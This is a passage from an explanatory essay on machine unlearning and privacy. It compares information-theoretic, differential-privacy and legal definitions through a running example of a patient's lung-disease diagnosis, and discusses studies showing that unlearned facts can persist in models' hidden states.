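and the same with the two models exchanged. The form comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect an algorithm's output. If δ is 0 and both procedures were equally likely beforehand, no set of weights can raise an observer's probability for either procedure above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1.

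All these definitions concern distributions, but Berg would receive at most one set of weights. She can't tell from those weights how likely each procedure was to produce them. Brimhall and colleagues also describe research on *forgeability*, in which a developer chooses and orders batches of the retained data so that training produces the same weights as a model that used the deleted data. In that case, no one can prove from the weights whether training included her record.

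### Marginal unlearning

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) proposes a test that requires no retrained model and examines how a single model responds to different inputs. The tester tosses a fair coin Z. If Z is 1, the tester draws an input from the retained records. If Z is 0, the tester draws it from the forgotten records with probability α and from the retained records otherwise. An observer sees only the model's output and tries to infer Z.

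A model satisfies *ε-marginal unlearning* if, for every set S of possible outputs,

| log [ P(Z = 0 | output in S) / P(Z = 1 | output in S) ] | ≤ ε.

When ε is 0, the output is independent of Z, so I(output;Z) = 0. For practical use, Xu and Strohmer replace the condition on every set with an upper limit on this mutual information. They also limit the model's error on the retained data, since a model that gave the same output for every input would otherwise pass. Their algorithm trains the model to minimise a weighted sum of the error and the mutual information.

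Z records where the tester found an input, whereas membership, Y, records how the hospital made the model. To connect the two, Xu and Strohmer prove a bound on the total variation distance between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. The bound has three terms. One depends on the two models' errors on the retained data, and another is √(2I), where I is the information about Z in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). The third is how much the retrained model's outputs differ between the two sources of inputs.

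The third term can be large. If all the forgotten patients are children and the rest are adults, a model that never saw the children's records may still respond differently to children. Marginal unlearning then requires a change that retraining without their records would not produce.

The test can also be too lenient. Suppose that 30% of the retained patients and 30% of the forgotten patients have a common disease, and that the model has memorised every diagnosis. It answers "yes" 30% of the time whether Z is 0 or 1, so its output carries no information about Z. A retrained model would get some of the forgotten diagnoses wrong, but the observer cannot tell the two models apart without seeing which patient each answer is about.

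Mutual information can also miss a leak when only one record is forgotten. Xu and Strohmer advise choosing α to reflect the relative numbers of forgotten and retained records, which for Berg means 1/10,000. The information about Z then cannot exceed about 0.00005 bits for any model, even one that prints her whole record when it receives her test results. Xu and Strohmer prove that with so little information, the odds on Z stay between 40:60 and 60:40 for at least 96% of outputs. But Berg's test results make up only 0.005% of the inputs, so her output can be among the exceptions. The condition on every set of outputs would rule out this model, because no retained patient's results lead it to print her record. A tester who prefers mutual information could instead draw half of the mixture from Berg's record, and the same model would then reveal 0.31 bits.

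### Detecting a forgotten text

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, adapt the method to language models. The inputs are passages of text, and the outputs are the model's probabilities for the next token. At each position t, they average these probabilities over the retained passages to get r_t, and over the retained and forgotten passages together to get d_t. The information about Z is then

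I = (1/T) Σ [ ½ D(d_t‖a_t) + ½ D(r_t‖a_t) ], with a_t = (d_t + r_t)/2,

where T is the number of positions. Training reduces I while keeping the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones.

Fano's inequality then limits how well anyone can detect the forgotten text. An observer who sees a position and a token drawn from the corresponding probabilities guesses Z correctly with a probability of at most

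1 − h⁻¹(1 − I),

where h⁻¹ gives the error rate between 0 and ½ that has the stated binary entropy. Suppose the observer is right 60% of the time, whichever way the coin fell. As with any guess at a fair coin toss, this accuracy corresponds to 1 − h(0.4) = 0.03 bits. In this symmetric case the bound is exact, and keeping I below 0.03 bits keeps accuracy below about 60%.

The same 0.03 bits can be spread less evenly. If 5.7% of draws from the mixture produce a token that the retained text never produces, the observer is right only 53% of the time overall but is certain whenever such a token appears. A limit on average accuracy therefore does not protect every passage.

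Xu and colleagues also prove a bound aimed at detectors that look for text the model finds suspiciously easy to predict. It compares the model's average surprise at each token of a forgotten passage with its surprise at the same tokens in the context of a retained passage. The difference is at most

2√2 √I / (γ(1 − α)),

where γ is the lowest probability that the model gives to any of these tokens in either context. In this formula α is the share of *retained* text, so 1 − α is the forgotten share. The bound goes to zero with I, but slowly when the text contains rare words. If γ is 0.01 and a tenth of the text is forgotten, a millionth of a nat still permits a difference of 2.8 nats per token, a factor of 17 in probability.

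The Forgetting-MarI experiments used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model was fine-tuned on a book, made to unlearn part of it, and compared with a baseline fine-tuned only on the rest. Forgetting-MarI came close to the baseline's accuracy in predicting retained, forgotten and other text, while gradient difference and two other methods removed too much or too little. A detector of training text also gave similar results for the unlearned model and the baseline. But the baseline may still contain information about the forgotten text, because one of the books, *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, was probably in GPT-2's pretraining data.

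In another experiment on that book, Xu and colleagues removed the sentences about Hermione, then those about Snape, then those about Ron. Forgetting-MarI kept accuracy on retained sentences at 60% throughout. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) on ordinary text reached 61,550 after gradient difference, compared with 38.5 after Forgetting-MarI.

But the model unlearned with Forgetting-MarI correctly predicted only 13% to 16% of tokens in the forgotten sentences, compared with about 35% in excerpts from another Harry Potter book outside the fine-tuning data. Sentences about particular characters may be harder to predict, but a gap this wide suggests that the method made the forgotten sentences less predictable than unseen ones. An observer could use that gap to infer that the forgotten sentences had been in the training data.

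### A game between two models

Brimhall and colleagues define *computational unlearning* with a game modelled on the cryptographic definition of semantic security. A challenger runs the training and unlearning algorithms, and an adversary with limited computing power tries to recognise the unlearned model.

1. The challenger describes both algorithms, and the adversary chooses a dataset.
2. The challenger trains a model on the dataset and gives it to the adversary, who chooses the records to forget.
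3. The challenger unlearns those records from the model and also trains a control from scratch without them.
4. The challenger presents the two new models in random order, and the adversary guesses which is which.

Unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above ½. The excess over ½ is negligible if it shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. The adversary receives the weights of both models in the white-box game, but can only query them in the black-box game.

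Some models can meet this standard. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case according to the most similar ones. Deleting Berg's entry leaves exactly the database that training without her would have produced, so the adversary cannot tell the two apart.

Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning algorithm can succeed for a neural network with random initial weights. The adversary has the original model and knows the algorithm, so it can run the unlearning itself and check which of the two models matches the result. The control almost never matches, because its training started from different random weights. If training is deterministic, the adversary can instead reproduce the control, so unlearning must give exactly the model that retraining gives. Brimhall and colleagues also argue that differential privacy strong enough to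 win the black-box game would leave a model no more useful than an untrained one.

The impossibility proof does not show that an unlearned network still contains the deleted record. For example, a training algorithm could output only a random 100-digit number and a count of the records. To unlearn Berg's record, the hospital keeps the number and lowers the count by one. This is exact unlearning, since the result has the same distribution as a retrained model. The adversary still wins, because the unlearned model has the original's random number and the control has a new one. The adversary learns which model descends from the original but nothing about Berg.

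Even so, someone with access to the original model may be able to recover the deleted data. Brimhall and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct it by comparing a model before and after unlearning.

Brimhall and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and tested four unlearning methods. The adversary used two scores. One came from a *membership inference attack*, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Most of the methods lowered this score below the control's, so the deleted images appeared even less likely to have been training data than they did under the control. The other score measured how far each model's predictions diverged from the original model's, and the unlearned models' predictions were often closer to the original's than the control's were.

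The adversary was right more than 60% of the time for every number of deleted images, so by Fano's inequality its observations carried at least 0.03 bits about which model was which. It was always right when an entire class was deleted, and also when tested on a method called certified deep unlearning, at every noise level tried. Some of this success probably arises because the unlearned model was derived from the original, as in the random number example. The abnormally low membership scores are stronger evidence that unlearning did not achieve its goal, because they differ from those of a model that never saw the images.

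### Unlearning from the deletion request alone

A hospital may no longer have the other patients' records when Berg asks it to delete hers. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies algorithms that receive only the trained model and the records to forget. It shows that for many standard ways of training, such an algorithm cannot reliably match the retrained baseline.

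A simple model flags anyone whose level of a blood marker is at least as high as the lowest level found in a training patient with the disease. Berg's level, 40, is the lowest, so the model's threshold is 40. The next-lowest level in the hospital's data could be 41 or 90. Training gives the same threshold in both cases, but retraining without Berg would give 41 in one and 90 in the other. The unlearning algorithm receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so its output must have the same distribution, which can't be close to both retraining results.

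An algorithm could avoid the contradiction by producing the same model for every dataset and request. Radić and colleagues rule this out by also requiring that a request to delete nothing leave the model nearly unchanged. If N datasets give the same trained model but N well-separated retraining targets, the algorithm's single output distribution assigns at least one target a probability of at most about 1/N. Retraining would produce that target almost every time, so the divergence between the two distributions must be at least about log N. Radić and colleagues measure this divergence with a relative of the KL divergence.

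A model can support such deletions only if it has stored what training would normally discard. Let S be the training dataset, now treated as random. For deletion requests 1 to K, let W_i be the model that retraining would produce after request i. If the algorithm recovers every W_i exactly, then

I(M;S) ≥ Σ H(W_i | earlier requests and targets, current request).

Each term counts only the information that the earlier targets did not provide. When recovery can fail, Radić and colleagues use Fano's inequality to subtract an allowance for errors.

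For the threshold model, suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with the disease and there are 16,000 possible marker levels, divided into 1,000 blocks of 16. Each block contains one patient's level, chosen at random. Ordinary training stores only the lowest level, which carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the data. Each time the hospital deletes the patient with the lowest remaining level, the model needs the next-lowest one. Supporting deletions of up to 100 patients therefore requires at least 100 × 4 = 400 bits. If each level may be recovered incorrectly 1% of the time, the minimum falls only to 388 bits.

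The requirement can arise even when ordinary training stores nothing about the data. In one example using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, every fitted coefficient is zero for all the datasets considered. Supporting the exact deletion of one record at a time still requires storing about 0.2 bits per record in the dataset.

These results create a conflict between patients, because the model must retain details of other people's records to let the hospital remove Berg's record later, and someone with the weights might extract those details. The lower bounds would not apply if the hospital kept the retained records or saved copies of the model elsewhere, but it would still be storing the information. The bounds also concern only guarantees that hold for *every* dataset and request. Gradient ascent on the forgotten data alone can work for some requests,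 and Radić and colleagues leave open whether large networks already memorise enough to support reliable deletion.

### Information that other records share

A model retrained without Berg's record will still recognise the disease if other patients have similar symptoms. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals train a joint model without pooling their data. A model retrained without one participant's data misclassified only a small subset of that participant's examples.

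Wei and colleagues argue that unlearning should preserve such shared information. Removing it would make the model worse at general tasks and would most harm the remaining participants whose data most resemble the deleted data. The model could also relearn the shared information from the remaining data. Xu and colleagues make a similar case about copyright. Suppose a model has trained on reports of the same event in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but its developer has permission to use only the *Post*. Unlearning should then remove the *Times* article's phrasing and perspective, but not facts that the *Post* also reported.

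Wei and colleagues express this distinction with the chain rule:

I(M;forgotten, retained) − I(M;retained) = I(M;forgotten|retained).

The right-hand side contains information unique to the forgotten data and *synergistic* information that appears only when the two datasets are combined. The paper treats the synergistic part as negligible because, in a standard approximation, the direct effect of the deleted examples accounts for most of the change in the weights. This could be a mistake for medical records. If Berg's record gives her diagnosis under a patient number, and a retained appointment list matches patient numbers to names, neither alone reveals her diagnosis, but the two together do. Retraining without Berg's record would remove this combination, but an algorithm that removed only the unique information might not.

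There are also reasons to remove shared information. If the aim is to stop the model from revealing a dangerous fact, it doesn't matter how many documents contain it. Deeb and Roger's definition requires removing every trace of the answer, including indirect ones, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered out an entire subject for the same reason. By that standard, unlearning has failed if the fact survives in the retained data.

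What counts as "shared" also depends on what the developer keeps. If a website had copied the *Times* article without permission and the developer kept the website, the article's phrasing would count as shared, and the retrained baseline would preserve it. A referral letter that quotes Berg's record would likewise preserve her diagnosis. Removing one record therefore protects her only if the hospital also finds and removes the copies and quotations.

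## Protecting a diagnosis that other people's data reveal

Even if the hospital deletes every copy of Nadia Berg's record and retrains its model from scratch, anyone who knows her symptoms can type them in, and the new model may predict her lung disease. Statisticians met the same problem decades ago with published tables and averages. As a result, much of privacy theory no longer requires that a release reveal nothing about a person, only that the person's own data add very little to what it reveals.

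### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict definition of disclosure. As *A Bayesian Approach to Data Disclosure* reports it, a disclosure takes place if a release of statistics lets someone determine a value relating to a known individual more accurately than they could without it. Let R be the release, Y the diagnosis and B the observer's background knowledge. Avoiding disclosure means that

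p(y|r,b) = p(y|b),

or I(R;Y|B) = 0, whatever B is. Perfect secrecy makes the same demand of a cryptogram.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful release can meet this goal. They illustrate the proof with a person's height. Suppose exact heights are sensitive, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an observer has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer learns little from the remark alone, but can combine it with the database to calculate Gross's exact height, even if she is not in the database.

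The general proof uses the release as the key of a one-time pad. Suppose someone tells Berg's employer, "She has the disease if and only if the number of patients over 60 in the hospital's table is odd." Before the employer sees the table, the number is about equally likely to be odd or even, so the message carries almost no information about Berg. If she isn't in the table and nothing else connects her to it, the table alone carries none, but the message and the table together determine her diagnosis.

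Dwork and Naor replace the odd or even number with a longer string. They assume that readers learn the answers to a set of questions from the release, and that these answers were hard to predict. A standard procedure called a randomness extractor converts the answers into a nearly random string r. The message contains the xor of r with the secret, along with the extractor's settings. Someone with both the message and the release can compute r and recover the secret, while someone with only the message can guess the secret hardly better than someone without it. For a secret of ℓ bits, the answers must have at least 3ℓ bits of unpredictability plus an allowance. They need more than ℓ bits because the secret may be correlated with them.

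Adding noise to the table would hide whether one number is odd, but it does not solve the problem, because an error-correcting code lets readers of slightly different noisy versions recover the same string. Assuming an observer with limited computing power does not help either, since the attack needs little computation once someone has found the secret.

Cryptographers can achieve a very similar goal, semantic security, under which an eavesdropper learns nothing about a message from its ciphertext. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, attributes the difference to the need for statistical data to be useful. A ciphertext is meant to be useless to anyone without the key, whereas the intended reader of a statistical table is also a potential attacker.

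Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived". Whoever wrote the message to the employer already knew the diagnosis and could have told the employer directly. The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold against all background knowledge, but not that ordinary statistics usually expose people. Ordinary correlations, which require no informant, are a more practical reason to give up Dalenius's goal.

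### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares what a release would look like with and without one person's record. Let K be a randomised procedure that turns a data set into a release, and let D₁ and D₂ be data sets that are identical except that one contains one extra record. K is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs in either order and every set S of possible releases,

P(K(D₁) in S) ≤ e^ε P(K(D₂) in S).

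Seeing the release can therefore change the odds that Berg's record was in the data by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and Naor give the example of an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover someone. The chance of coverage is almost the same whether or not that person's record is in the database. For a group of c people, the maximum factor grows to e^(cε). This is intended, because a useful release must reveal facts about large groups.

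Randomised response, a survey technique older than the definition, is a simple example. Each patient tosses a coin in private. On heads the patient truthfully answers whether they have the disease. On tails the patient tosses again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. The answer is then truthful with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A "yes" has probability 3/4 from a patient with the disease and 1/4 from a patient without it, and the reverse holds for a "no". The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. (The data sets compared here contain the same people and differ in one person's true answer, because the survey does not hide who took part.)

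If a patient is equally likely to have the disease or not, the answer carries 1 − h(1/4) = 0.19 bits of information about the diagnosis, and a "yes" raises an observer's probability from 50% to 75%. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a "yes" raises it only to 2.9%. The hospital can still estimate how common the disease is. If 30% of 10,000 patients have it, about 40% will answer "yes", and the hospital can calculate the true share to within about two percentage points. The protection weakens if patients toss new coins each time they answer the same question, because two "yes" answers from the same patient multiply the odds of disease by 9.

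### What a study of strangers reveals

Suppose Berg's employer knows that she carries a certain gene variant. The employer considers two hypotheses equally likely: that 90% of carriers have the disease, or that 10% do. The employer's probability that Berg has it is therefore 50%. The hospital surveys 1,000 other carriers by randomised response. About 70% will answer "yes" under the first hypothesis and 30% under the second, so the employer can tell almost with certainty from the results which hypothesis is true. The employer's probability that Berg has the disease then moves to 90% or 10%.

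| What the employer learns | Information about Berg's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Only Berg's randomised answer | 0.19 bits |
| The survey of other carriers | 0.53 bits |
| The survey and Berg's randomised answer | 0.60 bits |

Taking part reveals at most 0.07 bits about Berg's diagnosis, and staying out does not protect the other 0.53 bits, which other people's data reveal. Dwork and Naor acknowledge that a bad disclosure can still occur, but say that the presence of her data will not cause it and that nothing she does with her data could prevent it.

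This limit is defensible because the 0.53 bits come from the finding the hospital wanted. A definition that counts "carriers usually get this disease" as a breach of every carrier's privacy would forbid the study. Differential privacy is a sensible promise to someone deciding whether to participate. But it is a poor definition of what the employer knows, because the employer ends up 90% sure of Berg's diagnosis in a case where Berg contributed no data.

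### Definitions that keep the diagnosis as the target

*Epistemic privacy* comes from database auditing, where an auditor checks whether answering a past query could have led to a breach. Let A be the sensitive statement and D the statement that the answer disclosed. A remains private if no user could have gained confidence in it by learning D:

P(A|D) ≤ P(A) for every permitted prior P.

The possible worlds are the possible databases. The definition also has a version without probabilities, in which a user who did not know A must still not know it after learning D.

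For example, let A be "Berg has the disease" and D be "if Berg has the disease, she has the marker in her blood". D rules out only worlds in which she has the disease and no marker, so learning it can never make A more probable. If the four combinations of disease and marker are equally likely beforehand, learning D lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. The definition permits this because it allows users to lose confidence in A, and it would even permit an answer that proved Berg healthy. To protect *whether* she has the disease, the auditor must apply the condition to both A and its negation. P(A|D) must then equal P(A) for each permitted prior, which is the strictest grade of ignorance.

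The result depends on which priors the auditor permits. If the auditor assumes that users regard all patients' records as independent, other carriers' records give them no information about Berg, and the survey passes. If the auditor permits the employer's prior, the survey fails when the disease turns out to be common among carriers. The choice of priors also determines whether the test is practical. Efficient algorithms exist for independent records, but for some other families of priors no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

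*Pufferfish*, a framework that Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, makes the designer list the secrets, the pairs of secrets that observers must not be able to tell apart, and the plausible priors. For each pair, such as "Berg has the disease" and "Berg does not", and under every listed prior θ, it requires

P(R = r | disease, θ) ≤ e^ε P(R = r | no disease, θ),

and the same with the two secrets exchanged. No release may then change the odds on the diagnosis by more than a factor of e^ε.

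The survey of carriers changes the employer's odds from 1:1 to 9:1. If the designer lists the employer's prior and sets ε to ln 3, the survey violates Pufferfish, although randomised response satisfies differential privacy at the same ε. To comply, the hospital would have to add noise to the medical finding itself. If it announced only which hypothesis was true, it would have to announce the wrong one 19% of the time, however many carriers it had surveyed.

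Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed that differential privacy is the special case of Pufferfish in which the listed priors are those that treat records as independent. If a designer listed every conceivable prior, Dwork and Naor's impossibility result would apply again, because one of those priors links Berg's diagnosis to whether the number of patients over 60 is odd. The designer therefore has to decide which correlations an observer might plausibly believe in, and the guarantee does not cover any others.

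Paul Cuff and Lanqing Yu expressed differential privacy through mutual information in 2016. If X_i is one person's record and X_−i stands for all the others, their definition requires

I(R;X_i|X_−i) ≤ ε

in nats, for every person and every joint distribution of the records. They proved that this is weaker than ε-differential privacy but stronger than the common version that allows a small extra probability δ. For one randomised answer the left-hand side is at most 0.13 nats (0.19 bits), well below ln 3.

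Their definition allows any prior, including one with strong correlations, but assumes that the observer already has everyone else's record. The survey of other carriers then reveals nothing further about Berg, so I(R;Y|X_−i) is zero while I(R;Y) is 0.53 bits. If the records are independent, the conditional quantity is an upper limit on the unconditional one. If they are correlated, a developer who wants to protect the diagnosis itself must limit I(R;Y) under a stated prior, even though this also limits what anyone can learn about carriers.

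Real observers seldom know everyone else's record. In *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019) object that differential privacy assumes attackers who know and can influence all records but one. They think this assumption greatly overestimates attackers in many cases, making releases less useful than they could be. But an observer who knows less has more to learn from the population. The employer gains 0.53 bits from the survey because the employer had not seen the other carriers' records.

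### Inference by a language model

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting data from a generative model does not delete what the model can infer. In its example, a developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps data about similar people. A user then enters public information about the person, such as an address and demographic details, and the model combines it with patterns learned from the others to reveal the person's health status. The developer can find and delete individual documents, but a pattern is spread over many, and there may be no reason to delete any of them.

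Exact unlearning allows this because it rules out information about Berg's diagnosis only for an observer who already has the other patients' records. How much users learn from the model depends on what they already know. A lung specialist who knows how the disease relates to the variant may learn nothing from the model's prediction, while an employer may learn a great deal.

Bogen and colleagues also point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number could still generate it, because it has learned the format of phone numbers. This example is weaker, because a model that can print any sequence of digits will occasionally print the deleted one. Its outputs carry information about the number only if a different number would have changed them. Their image example meets this condition. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw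 a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photographs that showed him.

The right remedy depends on the complaint. If Berg objects only that the hospital used her record without consent, deleting it and retraining may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. If someone has already generated and stored a prediction about her, Bogen and colleagues suggest that she may expect its deletion too. If the model is only able to predict her diagnosis, they consider it more appropriate to suppress such outputs. In the terms used here, suppression hides the inference without removing it. A filter that blocks statements about Berg's disease may also need to store her name and diagnosis.

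Bogen and colleagues mention the view that training a model with differential privacy protects people well enough to make unlearning unnecessary. That could answer the complaint about consent, but not the one about inference. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each document is a record and 20 documents mention Berg's diagnosis, then at ε = 0.1, including those documents can change the probability that training produces a given model by a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4.

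### Measuring what the answers reveal

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective of unlearning in terms of mutual information. It divides a model's answer into sensitive facts, other content and style. Given the question, the new answer should carry as little information as possible about the sensitive facts and at least a set amount about the rest. This information is usually intractable to compute for a large model, so the paper's method, D2F, works toward the objective indirectly. A language model breaks each answer into separate facts, and a checker identifies the smallest set whose removal prevents disclosure. D2F then generates a replacement answer without those facts and trains the model to prefer it to the original.

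Their justification is an inequality. For a fixed question, let P_y be the distribution of answers when the sensitive attribute is y. For any distribution of answers Q that does not depend on y,

I(Y;answer) ≤ Σ p(y) D(P_y‖Q),

where D is the KL divergence. If Q describes safe answers, a model that moves towards Q for every value of y lowers the bound on leakage.

Cong and colleagues tested D2F on TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They report mutual information between the model's outputs and both sensitive and non-sensitive content:

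| Model | Forget set: sensitive | Forget set: non-sensitive | Retain set: sensitive | Retain set: non-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ReLearn | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| D2F | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Gradient ascent, which makes the original answers less probable, removed the largest share of the sensitive information, but it also destroyed most of the other content. ReLearn, which trains on alternative answers, also removed more than D2F and retained less. D2F balances removal and retention best of the three, but it does not have the least leakage, so a developer who cares most about secrecy might reasonably choose another method.

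The remaining 0.18 is not surprising, because some replacement answers depend on the secret. In one example, the original answer is that an author's father is a civil engineer, and the replacement is that he works in a technical field. A reader can no longer name the profession but can rule out most others. The replacement would presumably have been different if the father had been a florist, so it does not come from a distribution Q that is independent of the attribute.

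The experiment tests a narrower problem than that of Berg's diagnosis. Cong and colleagues treat an attribute as sensitive only if the answer introduces it, because they assume the user already knows any attribute mentioned in the question. They also did not invent a population of similar authors from whom a model could learn to predict one author's attributes. In a real hospital, the non-sensitive content that D2F tries to keep could include a list of medicines that identifies the disease. The more faithfully the model preserved this list, the more information about the diagnosis its answers would contain. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such implicit cues.

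### The European test for an anonymous model

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone can extract a person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, must be insignificant for everyone in the training set, and so must the likelihood that queries will produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may examine evidence such as tests against membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of training data.

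This test most resembles differential privacy with a less powerful attacker. Like differential privacy, it protects the people whose data trained the model and must hold for each of them, so a low average of mutual information over all patients would not be enough. But it assumes an attacker who uses reasonable means, much as Desfontaines and colleagues recommend, rather than one who knows every other record. Differential privacy also sets a relative standard by limiting how much Berg's record changes the outputs, whereas the EDPB sets an absolute one by asking how likely the model is to disclose her data.

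The two standards can give different results for a diagnosis that is easy to predict. If Berg's record is in the training data and the model reports her disease with 90% confidence, a regulator might consider this extraction. But a model trained without her record might report the same disease with the same confidence, which would show that the prediction came from other patients' data. Once the hospital has removed her record and retrained the model, the test for anonymity no longer covers her, because it applies only to people whose data trained the model. The prediction may still be personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal when a business uses it to build a profile of a consumer.

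A later judgment, *EDPS v SRB*, made the observer even more important. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people. If regulators apply the same reasoning to trained models, a model's weights could be personal data when Berg's employer holds them but anonymous when held by a company that knows nothing about her.

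## An answer missing from the output but present in the hidden states

A chatbot's users see only its replies, but a company that holds the model's weights can read its hidden states too. Suppose a developer has trained a language model to stop saying where an invented novelist was born. The replies no longer give the birthplace, but someone who can read the hidden states may still find it there. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) that most unlearning methods leave a model in this condition.

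### Information that the decoder ignores

Their theorem concerns the last step in producing a token. The context C is the prompt plus the reply so far. The network turns C into a final hidden state R, which is a list of numbers. A linear layer called the decoder turns R into a list V with one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token Z from them:

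C → R → V = WR + b → Z

The *semantic variable* S is the content of the correct response, regardless of its wording. If each prompt asks where a particular author was born, S is that author's birthplace, so its value varies across prompts.

Suppose half the authors come from Oslo and half from Lima, and the hidden state's position along some direction v is +1 for Oslo and −1 for Lima. In the original model, each unit along v adds 3 to the score for "Oslo" and subtracts 3 from the score for "Lima". The two scores for an Oslo author differ by 6, so the model outputs "Oslo" with probability 0.998. Now suppose unlearning changes the decoder so that each unit along v adds 3 to *both* scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so each city gets a probability of ½. The hidden state has not changed, and its sign along v still identifies the city.

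Let ε be half the gap between the largest and smallest effects that a unit step along v has on the scores. It is 3 for the original decoder and 0 for the altered one. Write the position along v as μ_S + ζ, where μ_S is the average position for answer S and ζ is noise with variance τ². If the noise is normally distributed and independent of C and S, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove, in nats, that

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

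I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

N is the *entropy power*, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The upper bound holds because changing the answer moves the scores, apart from a common shift, by at most ε times the change in μ_S, which can change the output probabilities only slightly. If ε is 0.1 in the two-city example, the bound is 0.014 bits, and the output carries about 0.007 bits. The lower bound does not contain ε because the decoder has no effect on R.

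The data-processing inequality gives I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;V) ≤ I(S;R), so the output cannot contain more information about S than the hidden state does, but it can contain much less. The theorem is meant to show that this gap can be arbitrarily large.

The lower bound guarantees nothing when the list of possible answers is finite, because μ_S then takes finitely many values and its entropy power is zero. The hidden state can still carry information about the answer. If τ is 0.5 in the two-city example, the sign along v identifies the city 97.7% of the time, so by Fano's inequality the hidden state carries at least 0.84 bits about the city.

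### Separating the weights from the prompt

A more serious problem is that the output bound conditions on the context and the hidden-state bound does not. A network with fixed weights computes R from C, so anyone who knows C learns nothing more about S from R or Z. I(S;Z|C) is therefore zero for every such network, even one that names every birthplace correctly. The assumption about noise fails for the same reason, because C and S together determine ζ, so ζ cannot vary independently of them.

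The hidden-state quantity, I(S;R), can be high in a network that has learned nothing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a transformation preserves all mutual information if it never sends two inputs to the same output. If we number all possible sentences, the numbers carry as much information about any property as a language model's representations do. The hidden states of a network with random weights carry full information about the birthplaces if each question gets a different hidden state, because the question names the author and each author has one birthplace. Unlearning lowers I(S;R) only if it makes the network give the same hidden state to questions that have different answers.

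To isolate what the weights contribute, we can return to an ensemble of worlds. Let Y be the birthplace of one invented author, Mara Voss, which is Oslo in half the worlds and Lima in the rest. The training text differs between the worlds, so the weights may too. The conditional mutual information

I(R;Y|C)

is what the hidden state adds to the prompt.

| Where the birthplace appears | Information in the hidden state | Information beyond the prompt |
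|---|---|---|
| Only in the weights | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only in the prompt | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| In both | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| In neither | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The table assumes that the network outputs whatever information it has. When the birthplace is in both the prompt and the weights, the conditional quantity does not detect it in the weights, so a tester needs prompts that do not reveal the answer. If the prompts are independent of Y and the weights, I(R;Y|C) cannot exceed the information about Y in the weights, which Deeb and Roger require to be zero.

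The argument about the decoder also applies here. The noise can come from random differences between training runs, and I(Z;Y|C) can be close to zero while I(R;Y|C) is close to 1 bit. But the decoder must be the same in every world, or its weights could supply information about Y that R lacks.

### What probes recover

Nobody can compute I(R;Y|C) for a large model, so researchers train *probes*. A probe is a small model, usually a linear classifier, that learns to predict a property from hidden states while the network stays fixed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that researchers treat the probe's accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the property is. It also cites work in which probes found the correct answer when the model hallucinated, so hidden states can contain an answer missing from the output even without unlearning.

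Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes that generate text. For each layer, they copied the unlearned model's decoder, trained the copy on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The three forget sets were 400 questions about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, a collection of BBC news articles, and questions about hazardous biology. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

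For almost every unlearning method, the probes recovered more about the fictitious authors than the model's output revealed. One of the news questions was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After three different unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on layer 28 of all three gave the correct year, 2005.

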